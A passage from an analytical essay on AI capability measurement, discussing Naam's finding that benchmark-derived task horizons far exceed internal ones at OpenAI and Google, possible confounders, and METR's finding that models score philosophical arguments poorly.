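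Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is very large even inside AI companies. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores for the same models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. His other ratios imply that the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

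Those figures probably exaggerate the effect of length. Requests that fail for reasons other than length, such as missing information, can greatly shorten a horizon measured at 80 per cent success. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. Still, a difference of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that much of the skill behind the long horizons does not carry over to ordinary work.

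Tillman expects compute extrapolation to spread to new fields as models learn to distinguish finer differences in quality. In another of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that cannot reliably tell a better argument from a worse one would gain little from another million tokens of revision, and a company that used its scores as rewards would be training on the same mistakes.
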